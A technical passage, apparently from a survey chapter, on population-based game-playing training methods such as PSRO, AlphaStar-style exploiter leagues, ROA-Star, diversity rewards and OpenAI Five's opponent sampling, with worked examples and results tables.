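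A learned response can miss the fourth strategy in round 3. Rock, paper and scissors all score 0 against the equal mixture, so switching between them brings the learner no closer to a win. If it never carries out the fourth strategy well enough by chance, it finishes training with a score of 0. The measured response gain is then 0, so the run stops and the mixture appears unexploitable. However, the mixture's true exploitability is 0.5, and the true equilibrium gives no weight to any of its three policies.

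Only the search for a response has failed, and nothing in the log would show it. Every entry in the payoff table is correct and the solver has found the right equilibrium for that table, so neither more evaluation games nor a better solver would help.

(Papers do not all report the same number for this mixture. Lanctot and colleagues add up what both players could gain, which gives 1.0, while others average over the players, which gives 0.5. Anyone comparing published results should check for this factor of two.)

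### When the method reaches an equilibrium

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium if the game has finitely many strategies and every response is an exact best response. Each round either adds a new strategy or ends the run, so the run must end. When it does, the best response in the full game does no better against the mixture than the policies already in the population. None of those policies can beat the mixture, because it is an equilibrium among them, so no strategy in the full game can beat it either.

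If players can choose from infinitely many strategies, such as any number between 0 and 1, the double oracle algorithm may never stop. According to *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020), it still reaches an approximate equilibrium in finitely many rounds in the continuous games studied there.

Learned responses break the second condition. A small error would do little harm. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Double Oracle*, proved that if every response scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the algorithm ends at a mixture from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. The bound holds in the missed-strategy example, where the learned response scored 0 and the best possible score was 0.5, so $\varepsilon$ was 0.5, equal to the exploitability of the final mixture. But reinforcement learning does not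 provide a value for $\varepsilon$, and calculating one would require knowing the best response that the learner failed to find.

McMahan and colleagues' stopping rule has the same problem. In each round, the two players' best responses give an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game, and the algorithm can stop once these are close. If a response is not the best one, its score is no longer a valid bound, and the algorithm can stop too early.

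Even with exact responses, double oracle can take very long to finish. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which both players pick a number and the higher one wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the highest number allowed. But if the population starts with 0, the best response is 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. If the players write their numbers with 20 binary digits, the algorithm needs over a million rounds, although the game takes only 20 steps to play. The response gain stays at 2 until the end, so it doesn't show progress. Zhang and Sandholm built this game to be difficult, and they note that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play.

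### Exploitability inside and outside the population

In the missed-strategy example, the mixture is unexploitable by the policies in the population and exploitable by a policy outside it. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, separate these two parts:

$$\text{exploitability in the full game} = \text{exploitability within the population} + \text{discovery gap}.$$

The first part is what an opponent can gain using only policies training has already discovered, which is 0 in the example. The second part, the *discovery gap*, is how much more the opponent can gain if it can use any policy in the full game, which is 0.5 in the example.

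The two parts need different fixes. If known exploiters still beat the main agent, it needs more practice against them or a better way of choosing opponents. More games among existing players will not reveal a large discovery gap. Wang and colleagues measure the gap by calculating an exact best response, which is possible because their games are small. In a large game, a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on the gap.

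Their new algorithm, Virtual Double Oracle, improves the first part. It is one of several methods that, instead of solving the table exactly, gradually shift weight towards policies that have been scoring well. These methods have to decide how much weight to give a newly added policy. Dinh and colleagues' method resets all the weights to be equal, which discards what the run has learned about the older policies. Virtual Double Oracle calculates how the new policy would have scored against the opponent's average play so far, and gives it the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. If two existing policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new policy gets a weight of 3, they are played 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the time, whereas after a reset each would be played 1/3 of the time.

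Using the full history was risky when responses were imperfect. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the response's chosen action with a random one 10% of the time, and separately by calculating the response against only ten sampled opponents. In both tests, the basic version of their algorithm was more exploitable than equal resets in Leduc poker and in a four-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. A version that discounts the history did best, but they chose the amount of discounting for each game after seeing the results. They think the undiscounted history puts too much weight on early, noisy responses. A league that uses past results to weight new exploiters could have the same problem.

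### The cost of the payoff table

Each new policy adds a row and a column to the payoff table, and every new entry needs enough games for a reliable average. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, give the example of a four-player game in which every player has ten policies. Adding the tenth policy for each player creates $10^4 - 9^4 = 3{,}439$ new combinations. At 1,000 games each, evaluating them takes about 3.4 million games. They estimate that training one response takes only around 10,000 games. By the same formula, a two-player game would need 19,000 evaluation games, almost twice as many as training. The balance would be different in StarCraft, where training takes far more games.

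Liu and colleagues avoid the extra games by reusing results from games the response plays during training. Their estimates of who beats whom are deliberately rough, since the response is still changing as it plays. They also keep only a fixed number of policies and drop a weak one whenever a new one arrives. They take some care to avoid deleting a policy that loses to most others but beats a dominant one. In their experiments, the method reached lower exploitability than similar methods that keep every policy.

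### How PSRO differs from a league

Researchers often list AlphaStar among the successes of PSRO. The two have much in common, but they produce different outputs at the end of training.

| | PSRO with a Nash equilibrium | AlphaStar's league |
|---|---|---|
| target | the equilibrium mixture of existing policies | the main agents for main exploiters, all frozen players for league exploiters |
| timing | one round after another, with fixed opponents in each | all twelve agents at once |
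| resets | each response starts afresh | exploiters return to the imitation policy, main agents never reset |
| kept at the end | a population and a mixture | one main agent per race |

The choice of target should depend on what the developers plan to keep. At the end of the rock-paper-scissors run, PSRO finds nothing to exploit, even though each policy in the population loses every game to one of the others. This result is correct if the developers keep the mixture and draw a new policy before each game. If they keep only the newest policy, they have an agent that always makes the same move, which is the same problem as with fictitious play. A main exploiter would have found this weakness immediately, because it plays against that agent alone.

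To keep the mixture, the developers have to store and run several networks, and an opponent who plays several games against the same sampled policy may work out which one it is. DeepMind still took this route at first. According to DeepMind (2019), the AlphaStar league produced a Nash distribution of agents, a mixture of the kind PSRO produces, for the matches against professional players.

Lanctot and colleagues measured the loss from keeping only one policy. In their laser tag game, two players move around a small map and score by hitting each other with beams of light. They repeated each training run several times, then paired players from separate runs. The table shows the percentage of reward lost in these pairings, compared with pairings of players from the same run.

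| map | two agents learning together | PSRO-style mixture | newest policy from that mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34% | 6% | 15% |
| small3 | 63% | 8% | 27% |
| small4 | 72% | 15% | 12% |

Agents that had learned together were badly overfitted to each other, and training against a population mostly fixed this. On two of the three maps, the full mixture of policies did better against unfamiliar players than the newest policy did alone. However, none of the players in this test had trained to exploit its opponent, so a policy could do much worse against an exploiter than these results suggest.

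The laser tag agents were trained with a parallel version of PSRO that is closer to a league than the original. In the original, each response has to wait for the previous one to finish, and it may spend much of its training relearning basic skills. The parallel version fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once, each against slightly outdated copies of the ones below it. This is faster but less exact. In two-player Leduc poker, the exploitability of both versions levelled off, and the parallel version was affected more. Heinrich and Silver's version of fictitious play, which learns an average policy, ended up less exploitable than either, though PSRO won more against weak fixed opponents. These mixed results are consistent with PSRO's poor performance against well-tuned self-play in Rudolph and colleagues' tests.

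A league makes similar compromises by training all its agents at once. Its exploiters train against main agents that keep changing, and the league doesn't compute the exact mixture of policies they should attack. In return, its main agents keep their skills from one exploiter to the next, whereas PSRO has no agent that keeps learning throughout the run.

### Choosing which response to add

The policy that wins most against the current mixture isn't always the most useful one to add. In Zhang and Sandholm's number game, each new number beats the last by the largest possible margin but brings the population only one step closer to the highest number.

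Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that this problem affects every rule that chooses the mixture from the payoff table alone. For any such rule and any number of strategies $N$, they can construct a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all $N$ strategies first, even with exact best responses. In some of these games with 100 strategies, different mixtures would lead to the equilibrium in at most three rounds. Choosing those mixtures requires information about strategies outside the population, which the table does not contain.

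Before adding a policy, the Global PSRO algorithm trains several candidate responses, one against the usual mixture and the others against random mixtures of existing policies. For each candidate, it estimates the *population exploitability*, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of policies could achieve if the candidate joined the population. To do this, it trains an opponent against the enlarged population while adjusting the mixture to resist that opponent. It then adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent trained to evaluate it.

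After about 154 million steps in 13-card Goofspiel, Global PSRO reached an estimated population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with a Nash equilibrium and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. Most of the advantage came from how Global PSRO selects among candidates. In smaller games, the advantage largely disappeared when the researchers picked a candidate at random or trained only the usual one. Other PSRO variants reward responses for differing from existing policies, which was less effective in these tests than measuring what each candidate added.

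Calculating exact exploitability in Goofspiel would have taken too much computation, so those figures also depend on a trained opponent and may be too low. The guarantee that Global PSRO reaches an equilibrium also assumes exact responses. In the missed-strategy example, the extra candidates would give more chances to find the fourth strategy. If neither they nor the evaluation opponents found it, the estimated population exploitability would still be 0, although every mixture of rock, paper and scissors has a true exploitability of at least 0.5.

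### Counter-strategies written by a language model

Another way to change the search is to have a language model write each response as a program, instead of relying on trial and error in the game. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the programs in Python. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code of the main opponents in the current mixture or a description of how they play. The program then plays against the mixture, and the rest of the loop is the same as in PSRO.

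The researchers compared having the model write the program in a single attempt, revise a losing program up to ten times, and act as part of AlphaEvolve, which produces many variations of a program and develops the best ones further. After 20 rounds, they tested the resulting mixtures in matches of 1,000 rock-paper-scissors throws against 43 programs, mostly from old competitions. In Leduc poker, the mixtures played 100-hand matches against a near-equilibrium player, one that always calls and one that folds whenever it can. The worst loss is the average loss against whichever opponent did best.

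| how the responses were produced | rock-paper-scissors: average score | worst loss | Leduc poker: average score | worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single attempt | 130 | 67 | 40 | 20 |
| up to ten revisions | 160 | 38 | 44 | 10 |
| AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 | 49 | 4 |
| reinforcement learning (PSRO) | −109 | 423 | 13 | 58 |

(In rock-paper-scissors, the revised programs came from prompts with the opponents' source code. The single attempts and all the poker programs used descriptions.)

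More searching reduced the worst loss in both games. The model also used the information about its opponents. When Hennes and colleagues left that information out of the prompt for single attempts at rock-paper-scissors, the average score hardly changed, but the worst loss rose from 67 to 614. The reinforcement learning baseline did unusually badly, so the comparison with it is less impressive than it looks. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent from earlier work, trained by self-play with a different learning algorithm, scored 165 with a worst loss of 16, which is better on both measures than any method in the table.

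An exploiter written as readable code makes it easier to see which weakness it exploits. One of the poker programs estimates how often its opponent folds and uses this to calculate the expected profit from a raise. It bluffs constantly against a player who always folds, and a developer can see why by reading the code. If the exploiter were a neural network, the developer would have to infer the reason from recorded games.

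A language model might also write down a strategy that reinforcement learning would almost never complete by chance, such as the fourth strategy in the example. But the model can miss strategies too, and the games tested here favoured it because its training data probably contained strategies for rock-paper-scissors. Hennes and colleagues call the worst loss "within population exploitability", which covers only the 43 programs in one game and the three opponents in the other. A stronger counter-strategy outside those groups would not affect it. They also leave open whether the method can work in games like StarCraft, where descriptions of the situation and the opponents may be too long for a prompt.

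## Making exploiters find different weaknesses

For each race, AlphaStar's main exploiters all start from the same imitation policy and earn the same reward for beating the main agent. Resetting an exploiter restarts its search, but nothing stops the new search from repeating the last one. Exploiters tend to learn whichever counter is easiest to reach from the starting policy. Once the main agent can defend against the easy counters, the exploiters may run out of time before they find one that works.

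Training repeatedly against one attack also teaches the main agent little about others. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* describes earlier defences in which an agent trained against an adversary (another word for an exploiter) and learned to resist it, but remained vulnerable to new ones. The researchers conjecture that the agent had faced too few kinds of adversary.

### Different starting policies

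Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *TStarBot-X*, when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent. Their agents played only Zerg, and their system generated game data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. The copied league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In each of several runs, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, with Zerglings or with Roaches, both basic Zerg units. The league as a whole built few types of unit.

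At this speed, a training period as long as AlphaStar's would have taken an exploiter more than ten days. With shorter periods, a newly reset exploiter could hardly catch up with a main agent that never stopped training, and the gap widened over time. More computing power may not fully solve the problem. Han and colleagues counted the units in AlphaStar's published games against people and found that its Zerg agent built only four types of fighting unit in all its games against other Zerg players.

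Their first remedy was to vary the starting policy. They took six overlapping sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit, building, upgrade or attack, and trained a copy of the imitation policy further on each set. One set contained worker rushes, in which a player attacks at the start of the game with the workers that normally gather resources. A *specific exploiter* does the same job as a main exploiter but starts from one of these six policies, and a stronger penalty keeps it close to that policy. It therefore doesn't have to discover its strategy by chance. (The paper contradicts itself about the reward. One passage says that these exploiters earn reward only for winning, and another that they also earn it for building what a human player built. Anyone copying the method should check the published code.)

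The second remedy was to let exploiters continue earlier work. When an *adaptive evolutionary exploiter* starts a new training period, the system checks the exploiter's frozen copies that no later copy has continued from. If any of these wins 20% to 50% of its games against the current main agent, the exploiter continues from the one closest to 50%. Otherwise it resets to its starting policy.

In one of the paper's examples, the exploiter's second copy wins more than half its games, so the exploiter leaves it in the league as an opponent and starts afresh. By the next period, the main agent has improved and the second copy's win rate has fallen to 48%, while the third copy wins 40%. The exploiter then returns to the second copy and tries to improve it. Always continuing from the most successful exploiter would be simpler, but in trials this could fill the league with strong exploiters that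 used similar strategies, which disrupted the main agent's training.

Han and colleagues compared the new league with the copied one for a week on the same hardware. The new exploiters used a much wider range of units, buildings and upgrades. The league as a whole performed only slightly better than the copy, but its main agents were clearly stronger. They were stronger even though each exploiter had half as many graphics processors as in the copy, which suggests that a main agent can learn more from varied opponents than from a few stronger ones. However, the new league also had twice as many exploiters, so the improvement may have come from their number rather than their variety.

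In the full 57-day run, the exploiters stayed competitive with the main agent until the end. The resulting agents won 35 of 36 games against four human opponents, two ranked Grandmaster and two ranked Master, one level below. This result wasn't due to the exploiters alone, because the team also gave the main agent hand-written rules for responding to certain units and later changed how it learned.

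The six starting policies all came from common human strategies, so no exploiter would have been dedicated to an attack that people rarely use. The team chose these six because they were more competitive than the others it tried.

### Different strategies to follow

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, kept AlphaStar's roles but assigned most exploiters a strategy to follow. Their league, ROA-Star, is the redesigned one that beat a re-run of AlphaStar's league on relative population performance. Its agents played only Protoss, and it had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

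The team grouped the build orders from about 121,000 human games by similarity and drew equally from each group, which gave 193 strategies. As in AlphaStar, the main agent practises following these strategies. For each strategy, the system keeps running averages of the main agent's win rate when it is supposed to follow that strategy and of its *execution deviation*. Execution deviation is the edit distance between the agent's actual build order and the target, which is the number of items one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The system tracks both because a low win rate may only mean that the agent failed to carry out the strategy.

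These averages determine which strategies the two new types of exploiter receive:

| | exploitative exploiter | explorative exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| assigned strategy | one of the 10% with which the main agent wins most often | one of the 15% that the main agent follows least closely |
| parameters after a reset | the latest main agent's | the imitation policy's |
| reward besides winning | for a small edit distance to the target | for each correct item until the first mistake |
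| type of weakness sought | poor control of units | lack of an answer to a neglected strategy |

An exploitative exploiter starts out as strong as the main agent and keeps the same strategy until its next reset, while the main agent switches strategies between games. The exploiter can therefore spend all its training on details, such as how to move its units in battle, and may find situations that the main agent handles badly.

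Explorative exploiters have to learn strategies that the main agent rarely uses, and edit distance is a poor reward for this. Suppose a target has five items, and the third is a special building that makes a surprise attack possible. An exploiter that makes only the four ordinary items is one edit away from the target, so it earns most of the reward without learning the surprise attack. The explorative exploiter's reward counts only the items before the first mistake, so skipping the third item leaves credit for only two.

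The training also pushes the exploiter towards the item it missed. Whenever the exploiter chooses something to build, this adds a loss of

$$L = -\log \pi(\text{missing item}),$$

where $\pi(\text{missing item})$ is the probability that the exploiter gives to building that item. The loss is large when this probability is small, and training reduces it by raising the probability. It doesn't apply to commands such as moving and attacking, so the exploiter can still learn to fight by trial and error.

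Huang and colleagues tested this on six neglected strategies of 16 to 20 items each. After 400 million steps, exploiters using AlphaStar's reward never got the last item right. Exploiters using the new reward and loss got it right 50% to 80% of the time when they had built every earlier item correctly. They must have completed the whole list in a smaller share of all games, since they also made mistakes earlier on.

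The system freezes and resets exploiters by AlphaStar's rules, but with time limits one tenth as long. A main exploiter has up to 400 million steps, or about ten hours, to reach the 70% win rate, and a league exploiter has 200 million. At each reset, the system picks the exploiter's new type at random: explorative (50%), exploitative (30%), or AlphaStar's original type, which has no assigned strategy (20%).

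Hardly any of the main exploiters can have reached 70% early, even with the new design, judging by the number of frozen copies. Over the full 50-day run, the main agent trained for 44.2 billion steps and the main exploiter left 113 copies. At the same speed, an exploiter that always ran to its time limit would have left about 110.

### How well ROA-Star worked

For comparison, the team re-ran AlphaStar's league for ten days on the same hardware. Late in training, its exploiters lost their edge over the main agent, while ROA-Star's main agent always had some evenly matched exploiters to play. Huang and colleagues then played each league's ten-day main agent against every player from both leagues, for 100 games each:

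| | AlphaStar re-run | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| win rate against the worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

No player in either league beat ROA-Star's main agent in more than 56% of games. However, this test was easier for ROA-Star's main agent than for the re-run's. ROA-Star's main agent had already practised against the players in its own league, and the unfamiliar players came from the re-run's league, whose exploiters had become less effective. The re-run's main agent faced unfamiliar exploiters from ROA-Star's stronger league.

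Part of the improvement also came from *opponent modelling*. ROA-Star's agents have an extra network, trained on human games, that estimates what the opponent is building out of sight. They also earn a reward for scouting when it improves this estimate. The team tested the two changes separately in five-day runs:

| league | main agent's win rate against its worst opponent |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar re-run | 6% |
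| with exploiters following random strategies | 12% |
| with opponent modelling | 19% |
| with the two new types of exploiter | 21% |
| with both (ROA-Star) | 50% |

Assigning strategies at random doubled the worst result, and choosing them by the main agent's record improved it further. The new exploiters added 15 percentage points on their own and opponent modelling added 13, but together they added 44, perhaps because varied exploiters are more useful to an agent that can recognise what they are doing. The opponents in this test were all main agents from the compared leagues, including ROA-Star's own, with no exploiters. The weaker leagues may have scored low mainly because ROA-Star's main agents were better players overall.

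The team also measured how varied the exploiters were. It recorded what each one built over 100 games against the same opponent, and calculated a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair. The score is the determinant of the table of similarities. For two exploiters with similarity $s$, this is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2,$$

which is 0 for identical exploiters and 1 for exploiters with nothing in common. ROA-Star's exploiters scored 0.229 and the re-run's 0.002. A single pair of near-copies is enough to bring the determinant close to zero, so a low score doesn't reveal how many exploiters are redundant.

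In the hardest test, three professionals who knew they were playing an AI each played 20 games against the final ROA-Star agent, in two sessions a week apart. They ranked between 19th and 39th in the world among Protoss players. They could study replays between games, and the team encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star beat one of them 12–8 and drew 10–10 with the other two.

ROA-Star led all three professionals at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. It finished level with two of them, so it must have lost more than half of its later games against those two. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players did not find a strategy that could keep beating it. That may be true, but the totals include early games, when the players had had little time to learn. With 20 games against each player, it's hard to know where the decline would have stopped.

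### Rewarding exploiters for being different

ROA-Star's exploiters need a list of human strategies. A more general approach is to add a reward for being different from existing policies. Researchers have developed it mainly for PSRO, where a new response $\beta$ trains against a mixture $\sigma$ of existing policies. In the general form given by Liu and colleagues in their work on simulation-free PSRO, the response maximises

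$$u(\beta,\sigma) + \lambda \cdot \text{diversity}(\beta),$$

where $u$ is its average score and the weight $\lambda$ determines how much diversity counts. If $\lambda$ is 0, this is an ordinary best response.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of diversity in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*. *Behavioural diversity* compares how often policies reach each situation and which actions they take there. *Response diversity* compares the policies' results against a set of opponents. The team's method uses both, each with its own weight.

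Behavioural diversity is hard to calculate exactly in a large game, but a neural network can estimate it. The network is trained to predict the output of a second, random network in situations that existing policies often reach. Its predictions are worse in unfamiliar situations, so the size of its error can serve as a reward for novelty.

Exploiters can behave very differently and still reveal the same weakness. In the invented example below, players 1 and 2 have no defence against aircraft. The first exploiter is already in the league, and the other three are policies that a new exploiter might learn. Scores run from −1 for always losing to +1 for always winning.

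| exploiter | against player 1 | against player 2 | against player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft from the main base (existing) | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| aircraft from a hidden base | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| early ground attack | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| losing on purpose | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The two aircraft strategies use different buildings in different places, so the second one counts as new under a measure of behaviour. But they win and lose against the same players, because both rely on the opponent lacking the same defence.

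Liu, Jia and colleagues measure response diversity as the squared distance between the new row and the closest row that a mixture of existing policies could produce. Here there is only one existing row, and the hidden-base strategy has the same results as that row, so its response diversity is 0. For the ground attack it is $1.2^2 + 0.6^2 + 1.2^2 = 3.24$, and for losing on purpose it is $1.8^2 + 1.8^2 + 0.4^2 = 6.64$.

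Suppose that player 2 is the target. What the exploiter learns then depends on the weight. The table gives its score against player 2 plus $\lambda$ times its response diversity, with the best option in bold:

| $\lambda$ | aircraft from a hidden base | early ground attack | losing on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.80** | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | **1.01** | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.82 | **2.32** |

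With no diversity term, the exploiter repeats the aircraft attack. With a weight of 0.25, it chooses the ground attack, which exposes a different weakness. But with a weight of 0.5, it maximizes its objective by losing every game, because no other policy in the table has such unusual results.

*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) warns about this risk of deliberate losing. Liu, Jia and colleagues reduce the risk by first training the response to score well and behave differently, then adding the reward for different results. A developer can also check each exploiter's plain win rate before adding it to the league.

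Response diversity has another problem, which is that it depends on the opponents in the table. Yao and colleagues give an example based on rock-paper-scissors. One player has scissors and upgraded versions of rock and paper, which also beat the ordinary version of the same move. The opponent has only the ordinary moves and has so far played rock and paper. The first player can add one of two candidates:

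| | against rock | against paper | against scissors (not yet played) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| upgraded rock | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| upgraded paper | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| candidate A: upgraded scissors | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| candidate B: half rock, half upgraded rock | +0.5 | −1 | +1 |

Against rock and paper, candidate A has the same results as scissors, so its response diversity is 0. Candidate B has new results and would be chosen instead. But B is never better than upgraded rock, so with B the player can guarantee at most 0.2 points a game against all three moves, the same as without it. With A, the player can guarantee 0.33 by using the three upgraded moves equally often.

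Two exploiters with the same results may still reveal different weaknesses, and the difference appears only when a new opponent joins the league. Deleting an exploiter just because its results match another's is therefore risky.

Yao and colleagues avoid the payoff table by measuring how far a new policy is from every mixture of existing ones:

$$\text{diversity}(\beta) = \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\beta(s)\,\|\,\pi(s))\big].$$

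Here $\pi$ ranges over the mixtures, $s$ is a situation that comes up when $\beta$ plays, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In practice, the team compares the new policy with a random sample of mixtures. A policy that only recombines existing ones scores 0, and candidate A gets credit for being a new move.

The team proved that, with exact best responses, their algorithm stops only at an equilibrium. Plain PSRO has the same property, so the proof shows that the diversity term does no harm in the long run, but not that it speeds up the search. Because the term measures behaviour, it would still reward the second aircraft attack.

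In eight-card Goofspiel, this version of PSRO won 58% of games against plain PSRO and 63% to 64% against two other variants. One of those was PSRO-rN, an early diversity-seeking algorithm by Balduzzi and colleagues that trains policies against the opponents they already beat. PSRO-rN lost 61% of its games to plain PSRO, so a poorly chosen way of seeking diversity can be worse than not seeking it at all.

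Liu, Jia and colleagues tested their two diversity terms separately and together in a simple game where players choose points on a plane. The exploitability of the final mixture was 0.13 without diversity terms, 0.14 with response diversity, 0.41 with behavioural diversity and 0.13 with both. The best possible mixture of the policies trained with behavioural diversity alone was about as good as in the other runs, but the equilibrium of the payoff table gave weight to the wrong policies. In a more complex football game, the version with both terms did best, beating the other methods in 60% of games on average, after the team had tuned the two terms' weights extensively.

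None of these experiments included a main agent that learned from the exploiters, so they don't show whether a diversity term would help a league like AlphaStar's.

### Using the main agent's own estimates

Another way to get more out of exploiters is to make each search faster, so that the league can run more searches. An exploiter rewarded only for winning has to finish a game to learn whether its actions were good. But the main agent has already learned to estimate its chances of winning in each situation, and Bairamian and colleagues use these estimates to give the exploiter feedback after every action.

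Their *Minimax Exploiter* trains against a frozen main agent that has a function $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the total reward it will earn if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each of the exploiter's actions, the system looks at the new situation $s'$ and finds the main agent's best option there. The exploiter's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{game}} - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q(s',a),$$

where $r_{\text{game}}$ is the ordinary reward from the game, $\alpha$ is a small weight and $\gamma$, just below 1, is the usual discount on later rewards. The second term disappears when the game ends. An action that worsens the main agent's prospects therefore earns more than one that improves them.

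An exploiter could abuse this reward by keeping the main agent in a bad position forever and collecting a bonus at every step. To prevent this, the team subtracts a constant from the estimate-based part so that it's never positive. Suppose a win is worth 10 points, a loss −10, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Ignoring the discount, the exploiter loses 0.16 points on a step where the main agent's estimated score is 6, and only 0.04 where it is −6. Since every extra step loses points, the exploiter has no reason to prolong the game.

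The weight has to be small because the main agent's estimates are often wrong, especially against an opponent it has never played. In Connect 4, Bairamian and colleagues used an opponent that looked only three moves ahead. An exploiter that relied entirely on this opponent's estimates failed to learn and lost most of its games, but one that combined them with actual results learned faster than an ordinary exploiter.

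The main test was a simplified league for the fighting game *For Honor*, with one main agent and one main exploiter. When the exploiter won 85% of its games against the frozen main agent, it joined the league and then started again from random parameters. The team compared the Minimax Exploiter's reward with three others: one for winning only, one for hitting the opponent and one for avoiding hits. They ran each for 24 hours three times. The Minimax Exploiter produced 11 successful exploiters in every run, and the best run with any other reward produced nine.

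The main agents that trained against the Minimax Exploiter also became stronger. The best of them played 1,000 duels against the main agent from each of three other leagues. It won 80% against the agent from the league with the win-only reward, 70% against the one from the league that rewarded avoiding hits, and 66% against the one from the league that rewarded landing them. The comparison used only the best run of each kind, and the team did not train new exploiters against the finished agents.

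In the Atari game *Boxing*, an exploiter with a simple hand-made reward of one point per hit learned faster than the Minimax Exploiter, because getting hit has few drawbacks in that game and constant attack is a good strategy.

Successful exploiters still became rarer when searches were faster. In a 100-hour run, the Minimax Exploiter succeeded 16 times and the ordinary exploiter 13 times. Since the shorter runs had already produced 11 successes in the first day, most of the extra 76 hours probably went into long or failed searches. Several exploiters may also have won in the same way, so the number of different weaknesses they found may be lower than the number of successes.

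The main agent's estimates may even lead exploiters away from some of its worst mistakes. In Timbers and colleagues' Go experiment, their AlphaZero agent still predicted a win with high confidence when it made the pass that lost the game. An exploiter rewarded for lowering its opponent's expectations would get no reward on the way to such a position, and would still have to find the win by chance.

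## Training without exploiter agents: OpenAI Five and later self-play systems

Every exploiter in a league uses computing power that could have gone to the main agent. OpenAI Five, developed around the same time as AlphaStar, trained without exploiters and still beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

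In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, who has unique abilities, earns gold and buys items. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, and weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps continually march along them. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only what is near its own units. OpenAI Five controlled each of its five heroes with a separate copy of the same network, and it could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

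OpenAI Five started from random parameters and, unlike AlphaStar, learned without any human games. But its reward included points for things like gathering resources as well as for winning, and hand-written scripts decided which items the heroes bought.

### Practice against past versions

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. The games against past versions were meant to avoid "strategy collapse" (OpenAI, 2018), another name for the forgetting that self-play alone can cause. AlphaStar's main agents played at least half of their games against frozen players, so OpenAI Five relied much more on playing its latest version.

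Every ten training iterations, the system added a frozen copy of the agent to a pool. Each past version $i$ has a score $q_i$, and the system draws it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}} .$$

A new version starts with the highest score in the pool. If the current agent loses to version $i$, the score stays the same. If the current agent wins, the score falls:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i},$$

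where $N$ is the number of versions in the pool and $\eta$ is 0.01.

The fall is larger for versions that the system rarely draws. To see why, let $w_i$ be the current agent's win rate against version $i$. In any one game against the pool, the score of version $i$ falls only if the system draws that version, which has probability $p_i$, and the agent then wins, which has probability $w_i$. The expected fall per game is therefore

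$$p_i \cdot w_i \cdot \frac{\eta}{N p_i} = \frac{\eta}{N}\, w_i .$$

The $p_i$ cancels, so how fast a version's score falls on average depends on how often the agent beats it, not on how often the system draws it. The score falls by an average of $\eta/N$ per game if the agent always beats that version and stays the same if the agent always loses, so versions that can still win stay in use.

The pool from the PFSP example shows how quickly this works. It had 100 frozen players, and the main agent won 95% of its games against 99 of them but only 10% against the last. If all the scores start out equal, the gap between the dangerous player and the others grows by an average of $0.0001 \times (0.95 - 0.10) = 0.000085$ a game:

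| games against the pool | dangerous player's share of them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 41% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

PFSP with $p=2$ would give this player 77% of the games as soon as the win rates were known. The delay mattered little to OpenAI Five because it trained so quickly. OpenAI reported that in 2018 it played 180 years of Dota 2 a day, which is about 2 million games, 420,000 of them against past versions. With a pool of 100, the whole shift would take about six hours. A pool ten times as large would need ten times as many games.

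The rule is simpler than PFSP because it needs no win-rate estimates or separate evaluation games, but it reacts slowly when the agent changes. Suppose the agent learns to beat the dangerous player 95% of the time. All 100 scores then fall at the same average speed, so that player keeps its 98% share until enough new versions join the pool. Under PFSP, its share would drop to 1%. If the agent instead forgets how to beat an old version, that version's score stops falling but never rises, so the agent plays it regularly again only after the other scores have fallen too.

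Like PFSP, the rule can bring back a counter-strategy that some past version used, but it can't create one that no past version had.

### Randomized games

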